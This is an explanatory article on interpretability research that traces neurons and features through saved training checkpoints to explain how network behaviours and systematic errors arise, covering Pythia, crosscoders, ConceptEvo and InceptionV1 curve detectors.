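# Tracing features through training checkpoints to explain how a learned behaviour arose

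## What it means to explain a learned behaviour by its training history

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over thousands or millions of small steps, until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The finished network often does things its makers never planned, including making mistakes that recur predictably. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, has mostly examined finished ones. Some researchers instead examine copies saved during training, look for the moment when a particular part appeared, and use that history to explain what the finished network does. The definition of an explanation largely determines whether anyone has explained the origin of a specific mistake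 in this way, or only the origin of things networks do correctly.

### A small network and its parts

Take an invented network that reads the spelling of an English noun and chooses between "a" and "an". It consists of a few dozen neurons. A neuron is a single unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. At the far end the network puts out a probability. For "apple", the untrained network might give "an" a probability of 0.25. The training procedure turns this into a loss, a measure of how wrong the network was, usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer: here −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Were the probability 0.8, the loss would be 0.22. The procedure then works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

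new weight = old weight − η × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

The factor η is the learning rate, and its planned course over training is the schedule. Each such update is called a step. Language models learn by the same procedure. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott writes that the correct answer is whichever word came next in the training text. Trott also explains that the loss developers plot is an average over thousands of contexts, so a smooth curve can hide many separate skills that the model learns at different times.

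A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one moment. Suppose the a/an network trains for 2,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100. At step 400 no neuron does anything recognisable. By step 600 one neuron's activation is high when the noun begins with a, e, i, o or u, and near zero otherwise. "Begins with a vowel letter" is now a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Here one neuron represents the feature, but in larger networks a feature is more often a direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons. The letter inputs, the vowel neuron and its connection to the output "an" form a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. In language models, circuits also include attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. To check whether the neuron matters, a researcher can ablate it by fixing its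 activation at zero. The network then writes "a" before every noun, including "apple".

However, the choice of article in English depends on sound, not spelling, so the network writes "an university" and "a hour". Its vowel-letter rule is a heuristic that works on most inputs, and the same neuron is responsible for both the correct answers and these errors.

### Who publishes checkpoints

Tracing features through training requires saved checkpoints, which most developers do not release. Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, observed in November 2026 that researchers often get only a language model's final weights, without the checkpoints, data or code that would show how the model developed. Much of the public work therefore relies on a handful of open model families.

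Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 separately trained versions of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Five of them come with 28 checkpoints each, saved every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and then every 100,000 up to step two million. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, saved 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They saved one before training, one at each of steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Anyone can reconstruct which text a Pythia model had been trained on by a given step. *OLMo* (2024) describes Ai2's first family of models, which came with more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, and *Olmo 3* (2025) promises every intermediate checkpoint of a far longer run. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November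 2026) describes the newest suite, which has 1,707 checkpoints across five model sizes, mostly 1,000 steps apart, and presents it as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, which limits the range of mistakes worth tracing in it.

A training history can be no finer than the spacing of its checkpoints. A thousand training steps of Pythia cover about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers often use only a fraction of the available checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) sampled ten checkpoints per model and acknowledges that two changes that seem simultaneous in one Pythia model may be separate events. Checkpoint labels can also be wrong. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared the contents of the files before using them and found that, in a widely copied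 set of checkpoints for the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, files with different labels contained identical weights, so a timeline built on them would have been wrong.

### Systematic errors and other failures

A systematic error is a mistake that a network makes predictably on a describable class of inputs. For example, a network that writes "an university", "an unicorn" and "a hour" chooses the wrong article when a word starts with a vowel letter but a consonant sound, or the reverse. If the same network also wrote "a orange" but handled "olive" and "onion" correctly, that would be a scattered error. No property of the input predicts it, and a second network trained from different random starting weights would quite possibly get "orange" right and miss some other word.

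What a real language model learns can depend on the training run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five small Pythia sizes nine more times each, changing only the seed, which sets the starting weights and the composition of the data batches. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers to multiple-choice questions were less so. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. Someone who traces one wrong answer through one run may therefore be studying an error that arose only because of the seed. Repeating the run is only a rough check, though, because two runs can also learn different heuristics, each with its own systematic errors.

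Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among their fifty training runs. Both were at the largest model size, and their final accuracy was far from that of the other runs of that size. They were also the only runs in which the loss suddenly spiked during training. Such a spike may explain why a network is poor in general, but it doesn't explain why a network that trained normally still writes "an university".

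### The case for looking at history

In an early argument from neuroscience, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but writing down the trained network takes millions of weights. People understand the code and teach it to students. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* argues that nobody understands the weights in the same sense, because most of what the weights contain comes from a complicated world that is hard to summarise. For example, three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but no one knows a comparably short account of good play in Go. The paper conjectures that the brain's rules of learning and development may also be far easier to understand than what those rules produce. This argument supports studying learning rules, but it supports studying checkpoints only as far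 as they reveal those rules at work, because a half-trained network has exactly as many weights as a finished one.

Naomi Saphra made a more direct case in 2023, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*. A structure in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful only earlier in training. Anyone who sees only the final network is liable to invent a purpose for it. In an example from Saphra's own work, colleagues had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The final networks alone could not show whether runs in the worse cluster were trapped there or were just slower and would leave in time. Intermediate checkpoints distinguished these possibilities by showing that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly tied to it as training went on, although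 some others did escape to the better one.

The same year, Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus, and colleagues turned the idea into a research agenda called developmental interpretability. Following developmental biology, they proposed to explain a finished network as the product of a series of phase changes, short stretches of training in which its structure changes abruptly. They hoped to notice a dangerous capability while it was forming. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) later widened the subject to the whole path from data through internal structure to behaviour on new inputs. Two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently. For example, if the a/an network had never seen a word like "university", the letter rule and the sound rule would have had the same loss on its training data.

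Their mathematics, which comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, also suggests how a wrong rule might hold its ground even when the data contradict it. Consider an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. Given *n* examples, the evidence against a solution is approximately

*n* × ℓ + λ × ln *n*

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Let the letter rule have a loss 0.01 higher than the full rule, because exceptions are rare, and a complexity lower by 5. The learner then favours the letter rule until about 4,200 examples. Make the exceptions half as common, so that the gap in loss is 0.005, and the switch comes at about 9,100. That would be a real explanation of a systematic error, one that predicts when the error should go away. The difficulty is that the theorem covers Bayesian learners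 with many examples, and networks do not train that way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the extension to ordinary training as a hypothesis.

There is also a practical reason to study training history. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recall that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO", and that the company responded by secretly adding words such as "female" to users' requests. This changed the outputs without removing the underlying bias. They judge most work on circuits to be descriptive because it shows what a network computes but not why that computation developed.

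### A timeline is a correlation

Two things that appear at the same checkpoint may be unrelated, as Saphra acknowledges in the essay: "Causal claims require interventions!" Many changes also happen close together early in training. According to studies collected by van der Wal and colleagues, Pythia models acquire several well-known types of attention head between steps 1,000 and 5,000, along with preferences about the order of adjectives. Anything else that appears in that window will coincide with all of them.

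Trott's *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how Pythia models learn to separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models began to do this around training step 1,000. In the smallest model, two attention heads in one layer began attending from the ambiguous word back to the word that settled its meaning as the model improved. To test whether the heads contributed to the improvement, the researchers ablated them at successive checkpoints and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. Ablation made no difference early on, because the ability had not yet developed, but it hurt performance later. It never removed the ability entirely, and it had less effect in larger models, where other heads did overlapping work. The heads are therefore only part of the mechanism.

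A feature can be present for a long time without having a measurable effect. Xun trained simple classifiers (probes) to read a piece of task information from the activations of six Pythia models. From step 1,000 onward, the probes succeeded almost perfectly at every model size. Xun then pushed the activations along the direction each probe had found, to test whether this would change the model's answer as expected. It had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and in four of the other five it moved the answer the wrong way. The intervention was deliberately simple and applied at a single place in the network, and in the larger models the measurement noise was as big as any effect observed, so the null results do not prove that the information went unused. They do show that finding a feature at step 1,000 is not enough to establish that it began to matter then.

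Researchers can test a timeline more directly by intervening on the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that copying learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint can produce an ability that checkpoint lacked. This is strong evidence that the model lacked the ability because it lacked those patterns, but it does not explain why training produced them when it did.

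### Three tests

To explain a learned behaviour, a researcher has to answer three questions, each with different evidence. The first, the mechanism test, is which structure in the network causes the behaviour. Passing it requires an intervention, such as ablation, because observing activations is not enough. The second, the history test, is when and how that structure formed. This requires checkpoints close enough together to catch the change, and some assurance that a feature at step 600, for instance, is the same one as at step 2,000. Researchers have built tools to help match features this way, such as crosscoders, which are dictionaries of features learned jointly from several checkpoints. The third, the cause test, is whether something in the data, the objective (the quantity being optimised) or the schedule produced the structure. To pass it, a researcher has to change the suspected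 factor, retrain the network and get a different result.

Progress on the last of these is possible without knowing the mechanism. The Pythia team retrained models for the final 7 or 21 per cent of training on data in which most pronouns were feminine. This reduced the bias measured on the benchmark they had targeted. The result links the bias to the data without identifying any neuron or circuit that carries it.

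The opposite failure is easier to overlook: the mechanism and timeline are well established, but the proposed cause is plausible and untested. A team might study why the a/an network writes "an university". They ablate the vowel neuron and the error disappears. The checkpoints show the neuron forming between steps 400 and 600, just as the error appears, and ablation has no effect before that window and a full effect after it. The results hold across ten seeds. The team then finds that fewer than one noun in 200 in the training data breaks the letter rule, and concludes that the network errs because exceptions are rare. A second team makes the exceptions ten times as common and retrains the network, but it still writes "an university". When they restore the original data and let the learning rate fall later in training, the error is gone by step 1,500. The original schedule had nearly stopped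 learning soon after the vowel neuron formed, before anything subtler could develop. The first team's checkpoints could not have revealed this, because rare exceptions and an early end to learning would have produced the same timeline.

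## Following one neuron or feature from checkpoint to checkpoint

Every neuron in a network has a fixed position, so a researcher can examine neuron 300 at step 1,000 and again at step 2,000, but it may no longer respond to the same thing. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) measures this change in a language model for code. It takes pieces of a programming language's grammar, such as the keyword "for", and identifies the 5 per cent of neurons that respond most to each one. The model's loss on these pieces reached its floor within the first 4 per cent of training. As training continued, the model came to depend more on whichever neurons responded most strongly at the time, but the neurons in that group kept changing.

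A mistake could persist in the same way. If a network writes "an university" from step 600 to step 2,000, the neuron responsible at the end may have had nothing to do with the error at the start. Drift does not always occur, since other researchers have found neurons that recur even in networks with different seeds. But researchers who use the history test need some assurance that drift has not occurred, and how they can get that assurance depends on what they track.

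### Weights and individual errors

Weights are the simplest things to follow because they don't need interpreting. In *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) followed the weights of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Every 1,600 steps, they saved the weights and the network's answer for each of 50,000 test photographs. They didn't save activations because those would have taken up too much storage.

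These records showed that the network learned the category "mushroom" easily but got several mushroom photographs wrong throughout training. The mushrooms it missed were white or orange, while the ones it recognised were red. The engineers using the system concluded that the network relied on colour. That is plausible, but the category had only 50 test photographs, and the engineers did not look for the part of the network responsible or retrain the network with more white mushrooms.

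The engineers did try to connect weights to answers in another category, "gong". A filter is a small set of weights that an image network applies at every position in the picture. Two filters changed sharply at the same moments as the network's answers on many gong photographs, so the engineers expected them to matter for recognising gongs. When they switched both filters off, the network recognised gongs as well as before, so the shared timing had not identified the mechanism. Liu and colleagues attribute the unchanged performance to redundancy, since networks of this type can lose several layers without much harm.

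Two other filters, in the first layer, never changed during training. Switching them off did no damage, whereas switching off randomly chosen filters from the same layer produced a few thousand extra mistakes. The engineers suspected that too high a learning rate at the start had killed the two filters. If so, they had found a fault in the training setup, but it didn't explain any of the network's errors.

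### What a single neuron responds to

*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tracks what neurons in image networks respond to. Its method, ConceptEvo, places neurons from different checkpoints, and even different networks, on one map, where neurons that respond to similar things lie close together.

The method starts from one fully trained network, the base. For each neuron, it collects the ten photographs that produce the highest activation. Then, for each photograph, it lists the neurons that have it in their top ten, shuffles the list and pairs adjacent neurons. It repeats the shuffling and pairing many times, so neurons that share many photographs are paired more often.

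Each neuron also has a position on the map, a list of 30 numbers that are random at first. For a pair with positions *v* and *w*, and a few randomly chosen neurons with positions *r*, the method adjusts the positions to lower

−log σ(*v* · *w*) − Σ log(1 − σ(*v* · *r*)) − Σ log(1 − σ(*w* · *r*))

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and *v* · *w* is large when the two positions point the same way. Lowering the first term moves paired neurons closer together, and lowering the others moves them away from the random ones.

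ConceptEvo uses photographs to link the base neurons to other checkpoints. It gives each photograph a position, chosen so that the average position of a base neuron's top ten photographs is close to the neuron's own position. It then places a neuron from any other checkpoint at the average position of that neuron's top ten. Suppose that, on a two-dimensional map, photographs of sky and sea lie at (0, 3) and (1, 4), and photographs of two cars lie at (4, 0) and (5, 1). A neuron that responds most to the sky and the sea after five epochs (passes through the training data) is placed at (0.5, 3.5). If it responds most to the two cars after 20 epochs, it has moved to (4.5, 0.5).

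The map reflects only a neuron's strongest responses. It also places a neuron that responds to two unrelated things somewhere between them, so it is poorly suited to tracking neurons that start responding to additional, unrelated things during training.

To check whether the map groups neurons sensibly, Park and colleagues showed 260 online workers sets of six neurons, each represented by nine image patches. Five of the six came from the same group and one was chosen at random. The workers selected the neurons that seemed to belong together. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the group from the random neuron, they scored 0.90 for neurons from the base network. They scored 0.86 for groups that mixed networks and epochs, so most of the coherence remains when neurons come from different checkpoints.

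A coherent group of neurons may not affect the network's answers, so the researchers tested for an effect separately. They estimated how much each neuron's change between two epochs had helped the network recognise a category, then replaced neurons' later activations with their earlier ones. Accuracy fell most when they did this to the quarter of neurons with the highest estimates.

In VGG16, an older image network, a neuron that had responded to orange circles came to respond to hands, and this change helped with 92 per cent of the photographs in the category "bow tie". More than 70 per cent of the photographs in that category show a person wearing one. A network that uses hands to recognise bow ties could well miss a bow tie lying on a table, which would be a systematic error caused by the data. Park and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

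### Two badly trained networks

The researchers used the map to examine networks that had trained badly. The first was a VGG16 trained with a learning rate of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.01. In a healthy network, the neurons spread out over the map as they come to respond to more varied things. The researchers measured this spread by differential entropy, which is higher when positions vary more. It rose from 1.10 at epoch 0 to 2.09 at epoch 207 in a healthy VGG16. In the network with the high learning rate, it fell from 1.89 at epoch 3 to 1.48 at epoch 12, then to −1.80 at epoch 13. Almost all neurons in that network's last convolutional layer (the last layer made of filters) came to respond mainly to plain background, and 40 more epochs of training did not restore the lost features.

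The narrowing began before accuracy reached zero, so an engineer watching the map could have stopped the run early. Another network, InceptionV3, was also trained with too high a learning rate, but its spread fell only to 1.32 and the network recovered within a few epochs.

The second VGG16 lacked dropout, a technique that switches neurons off at random during training to discourage memorisation. By epoch 30 this network classified 99 per cent of its training photographs correctly but only 37 per cent of the test photographs. As its training accuracy rose from about 50 to 75 per cent, its neurons moved an average of 0.000176 on the map, compared with 0.000290 in the healthy network over the same gain. The difference was much smaller between 25 and 50 per cent (0.000194 against 0.000208), and in a newer network, ConvNeXt, overfitting barely slowed the neurons. Slow movement is therefore weak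 evidence of overfitting, which the gap between training and test accuracy already shows.

*Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) found a similar pattern with a method that does not require training a map. An automatic labeller scores how well each word on a list describes a neuron. The neuron's position is then a weighted average of the positions that an existing text model assigns to those words. Because the words also have positions, a researcher can mark "stairs" on the map and see which neurons move towards it. In a run with too high a learning rate, the network reached only 3 per cent accuracy and its neurons stayed bunched together. The average distance from a word to the nearest neuron was 0.47, compared with 0.38 in a normal run.

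Both methods diagnosed failed training runs rather than specific mistakes. The researchers had chosen the bad settings themselves, so they already knew the cause. The damage was also general, since no property of the input singles out the errors of a network that is right only 3 per cent of the time. The white mushrooms are a better example of a specific mistake, although nobody found the mechanism behind it.

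### A neuron for German text

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed one neuron by its index and had good reason to think it remained the same. The activation of this neuron, number 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, distinguishes German text from English. A single threshold on that activation separated the two languages with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 would mean it caught all the German and never mistook English for it.

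The German neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens. It also affects the model's predictions through later neurons, which detect the start of a familiar German three-token sequence and predict the last token, but only if the German neuron is active.

To measure these effects, the researchers ablated the neuron by fixing it at its average activation on English text. They measured the direct effect by ablating the neuron while holding the later parts of the model at their normal values. They measured the indirect effect by leaving the neuron intact and giving the later parts the values they take when it is ablated.

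The neuron and the model's ability to complete the German sequences both appeared around checkpoint 10, by the paper's numbering. They were independent at first, and until about checkpoint 30 ablating the neuron made almost no difference to the model's performance on the sequences. The effect then grew gradually, and by the end of training ablation more than doubled the model's loss on them. On German text in general, ablation raised the loss by 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20 and by over 10 per cent at checkpoint 100.

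Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, meaning one made of parts that already existed. Here the parts were a detector for German and a set of neurons that completed German sequences, each of which was useful before training connected them. Dating the circuit by when its neuron appeared would have placed its origin at checkpoint 10, before the connection existed. Only ablation at successive checkpoints revealed the later date.

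The same study shows that a neuron chosen for its large effect may not be typical. The researchers found 229 neurons that separated German from English well at some point in training. Most stopped doing so between checkpoints 10 and 15, and most never had a noticeable effect on the loss. Neuron 669 was the exception, and the researchers chose it because it had the largest effect.

It is still unclear why the circuit formed during training. The model could already predict the sequences at checkpoint 10, and connecting them to the German neuron hardly improved its predictions. The researchers speculate that the connection stops unrelated text from triggering German completions. They also suspect that the burst of learning around checkpoint 10 is partly due to Pythia's warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from a low value, but they did not test this by retraining the model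 with a different warm-up. The study therefore passes the mechanism and history tests, at least for sequences selected because the neuron mattered to them. It does not establish the cause, and the behaviour it explains is a correct one.

### Directions across many neurons

The German neuron is unusually specialised. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually have to follow a direction across many neurons. They do this with a crosscoder, a joint dictionary of features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a self-described preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, introduced crosscoders to compare layers and models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to compare checkpoints of a single model.

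A crosscoder is itself a small network. For each token of text, it reads the activations from all the chosen checkpoints together and converts them into one long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild each checkpoint's activations from that shared list. Let *f*ᵢ be the activation of feature *i* on the token, and *d*ᵢ,c the feature's direction at checkpoint *c*. The rebuilt activations at checkpoint *c* are

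âc = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ,c + a constant

If ac stands for the true activations, the crosscoder's loss is

Σc ‖ac − âc‖² + λ Σc Σᵢ Ω(*f*ᵢ × ‖*d*ᵢ,c‖)

The first term measures how badly the crosscoder reconstructs the activations. The second penalises every feature it uses, where Ω is an increasing function and λ sets the penalty's strength. The double bars mean length, and the length of *d*ᵢ,c is the decoder norm of feature *i* at checkpoint *c*. If a feature is absent at some checkpoint, a nonzero norm there adds to the penalty and worsens the reconstruction, so training shrinks it towards zero. A plot of the decoder norm across checkpoints therefore shows how the feature develops over training.

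This example reduces the earlier invented a/an network to two neurons and three checkpoints. The feature "begins with a vowel letter" has an activation of 2 on the word "apple".

| Step | Direction | Decoder norm | Contribution to the two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 600 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (1.2, 0) |
| 2,000 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |

The feature is absent at step 400, present at step 600 and stronger at step 2,000. Its direction also changes, from lying entirely along the first neuron at step 600 to lying mostly along the second by step 2,000. Someone who followed only the first neuron would see no change between those two steps. If Ω returns its input, the penalty for this feature is λ × 2 × (0 + 0.6 + 1.0), or 3.2λ. Giving the feature a norm of 0.5 at step 400 would add λ to the penalty and, if the reconstruction was otherwise perfect, introduce an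 error of (2 × 0.5)², or 1.

Because the checkpoints share one list of feature activations, the crosscoder represents a feature well only if it responds to much the same inputs throughout training. This makes errors harder to trace. For example, if the letter rule gradually turned into the correct sound rule, the crosscoder might show one feature fading and another growing instead of a single feature whose meaning shifted.

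### When features form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000, and their largest dictionary had 98,304 features. To check that the decoder norm measures what it should, they trained probes at each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active. The probes made fewer errors where the norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87 between norm and error.

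Some features were present in the random starting weights. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that depend on the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features that another language model had rated for complexity.

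The loss falls quickly well before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. During this period, the model's predictions came to match those frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value that frequencies alone allow. If they are right, an error that appears in the first few hundred steps may reflect common word pairs, and a search for the feature behind it could find nothing.

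The features' directions also changed most around the same time. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, and it turned slowly from then on. Ablating a few tens of features disrupted performance on simple tasks, including subject–verb agreement, so the dictionary contains features that affect the model's answers.

### Faults in the method

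The choice of checkpoints limits what a crosscoder can find. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so the turning point "around step 1,000" may have come a few hundred steps earlier. After step 47,000, the checkpoints that Ge and colleagues selected are about 14,000 steps apart, and the crosscoder would miss a feature that appeared and disappeared between two of them. Adding checkpoints would narrow these gaps, but the memory and computation required rise in proportion to the number of checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which studies grammatical features in two or three checkpoints at a time, reports that when checkpoints were further apart in training, more dictionary entries never activated and reconstruction was slightly worse.

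A crosscoder can also produce feature histories that reflect its dictionary more than the model. Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long passages of repeated text, each of which appeared and vanished abruptly and existed only during its own stretch of training. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one feature of this type, and larger dictionaries divided the same history into more pieces. This suggests that the model kept one ability over that period, although the plot appears to show it repeatedly losing an ability and acquiring a new one. The researchers describe such splitting as rare and mostly confined to features that are active often, and they think it may reflect small, real changes in what the feature responds to.

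Features that seem exclusive to one checkpoint deserve particular suspicion. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that features exclusive to one model tended to activate on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) reported a more serious fault. Language models produce a few extremely large activations at certain positions in a text. Because of these, a single direction in the middle layers can account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations. A dictionary can rebuild that direction from one feature or from many different combinations of features. If the dictionary's training limits only how many features may be active at once, all these solutions are equally good,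 and which one it finds depends on the random seed. Ablating one member of such a combination disrupts the rest, so these arbitrary features look very important. In dictionaries for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart when the researchers retrained the dictionary from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

Crosscoder features can also depend on the random seed. Delisle and Tan trained several crosscoders to compare step 71,000 of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with its final checkpoint. Only 2.7 per cent of the top 50 features recurred from one seed to another. When they removed the dominant direction from both checkpoints, the figure rose to 93 per cent. Across the whole dictionary, roughly two thirds of the features recurred with or without this correction.

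They also used a different type of crosscoder to count features that seemed to exist at only one of the two checkpoints. With a small penalty for using features, 13 per cent of the dictionary appeared to be present at step 71,000 and gone by the end of training. Tripling the penalty reduced this to 0.15 per cent, so the amount the model appeared to have forgotten depended mainly on this crosscoder setting.

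The timing results from Ge and colleagues are probably less vulnerable, because they describe general patterns across a large dictionary rather than the 50 top-ranked features. Their crosscoders also limit the use of features differently, and Delisle and Tan did not test that design on checkpoints. The danger is greater for an explanation of a single error, which usually starts by ranking features and keeping the few that matter most. Before basing a history of the error on them, a researcher should retrain the crosscoder from another seed and check that the same features reappear.

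## Curve detectors in image networks

Researchers can interpret some neurons one at a time, without a crosscoder. The best-known examples are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014 trained on ImageNet. A group that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah studied them for months and published the results in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether neurons respond to meaningful properties of images, although most accepted that the first layer of an image network usually contains edge detectors. Curves are only slightly more complicated than edges and are easy to draw, and curve detectors are close enough to the input for researchers to trace their connections all the way back to it.

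The group concentrated on ten neurons in a layer called 3b. Each has a preferred orientation, such as an arch or a bowl, and its activation falls gradually as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Brightness, colour and texture make little difference. Training rewarded the network only for naming the right category, so these neurons are a by-product of learning to classify images.

### Testing what the neurons respond to

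Much of the evidence concerns neuron 379, which is active in about 11 per cent of cases across the dataset. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks. To rule out the possibility that it was a clock detector, the researchers identified the features in the previous layer that had raised its activation on each photograph. These features picked out the curved outline.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. Images with high activations nearly always showed curves. Low activations were far more common and came from a much more mixed set of images. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total, a modest share for a neuron that supposedly detects only curves. Part of the shortfall was due to labelling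 error, because many of the images Cammarata had marked as unrelated contained faint curves.

The researchers then rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. As that neuron's activation fell, another's rose, and together the ten covered most orientations, with two large gaps. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help to fill these gaps. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a single network's activations as a longer list of features, to InceptionV1's early layers and found more curve detectors in the gaps. The network therefore probably does detect curves at those angles, though a researcher who looked only at single neurons might have predicted that it would miss them.

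Photographs rarely contain clear curves, so the researchers also drew their own, varying the orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or radius could alter the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers called the detectors fragile but did not connect this to any photograph that the network misclassified.

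### Building a curve from edges

*Curve Circuits* (2021) deals with how the network computes these responses. The curve neurons are built from neurons that respond to lines and edges, and a simplified, invented detector for arches shows the principle. Suppose that it looks at three neighbouring positions from left to right. At each position, earlier neurons report whether the edge there is rising, flat or falling:

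| Position | Rising edge | Flat edge | Falling edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The detector adds the weights for the edges present, subtracts 1.5 and replaces any negative result with zero. An arch rises, flattens and falls, so its total is 3 and the activation is 1.5. A straight horizontal line totals 1, and a bowl, which falls and then rises, totals −1, so both produce an activation of zero. Rotating every preferred edge by the same angle gives a detector for curves at another orientation.

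InceptionV1 spreads curve detection over more layers. It has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, the third of which is 3b. The curve neurons in the layer before 3b also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in 3b do not.

To check their understanding, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand. Its artificial curve neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence about a mechanism, because a vague or mistaken account would have been hard to turn into working weights. However, the work explains a neuron's correct response to curves, and all of its evidence comes from the finished network.

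Studying the finished network did not explain why these neurons also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, an effect the group named "combing". They may do so because the training photographs contain many wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim. The effect might also help the network detect fur, or it might be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detector. Combing also occurs in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, so it does not depend on ImageNet in particular. Scenes can contain wheels and clocks too, so that explanation remains possible. Checkpoints could show whether combing appeared together with the response to curves or later. Testing whether wheels and clocks cause combing would require retraining the network on photographs without them.

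### When the early layers settle

No published study seems to have followed curve detectors through a network's checkpoints. Their mechanism has been explained more thoroughly than that of any other neurons in an image network, but researchers have to use studies of other things to infer when they formed.

The oldest evidence is about whole layers and comes from 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined an image network at several points in training. For a sample of features, they displayed the image pattern that caused the strongest activation. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper ones took 40 to 50. Curve detectors are in the lower part of InceptionV1, so they probably formed early. The displays were a rough guide, though, because they could change abruptly whenever a different photograph began to produce the strongest activation.

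*IRIS* (2026) measures something closer to curve detection. It tracks orientation selectivity, the degree to which parts of a network prefer lines at a particular angle, through the public checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The early layers are the most selective and reached their mature level very early in training, while later layers gradually became less selective. This fits the idea that the features needed to build a curve detector are available early. But OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 is a transformer, built around attention heads instead of the filters in InceptionV1, and parts of a network that prefer lines at one angle don't necessarily detect curves.

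Curve detectors may develop similarly in different networks. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes families of neurons that detect the same thing in different orientations or colours, and reports that the same families seem to recur across models. If so, curve detectors are not an accident of one random seed, and something common to these networks or their data must favour them, though recurrence alone cannot identify what.

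Some neurons in other networks did change roles during training. MIT CSAIL's page for its Network Dissection project describes neurons that first detected simple things such as "road" and later more complex ones such as "car". Park and colleagues saw a similar progression in InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, where one neuron first responded to dark backgrounds and later to heads with a dark eye. A curve detector could have started as an edge detector, but nobody has checked whether any did.

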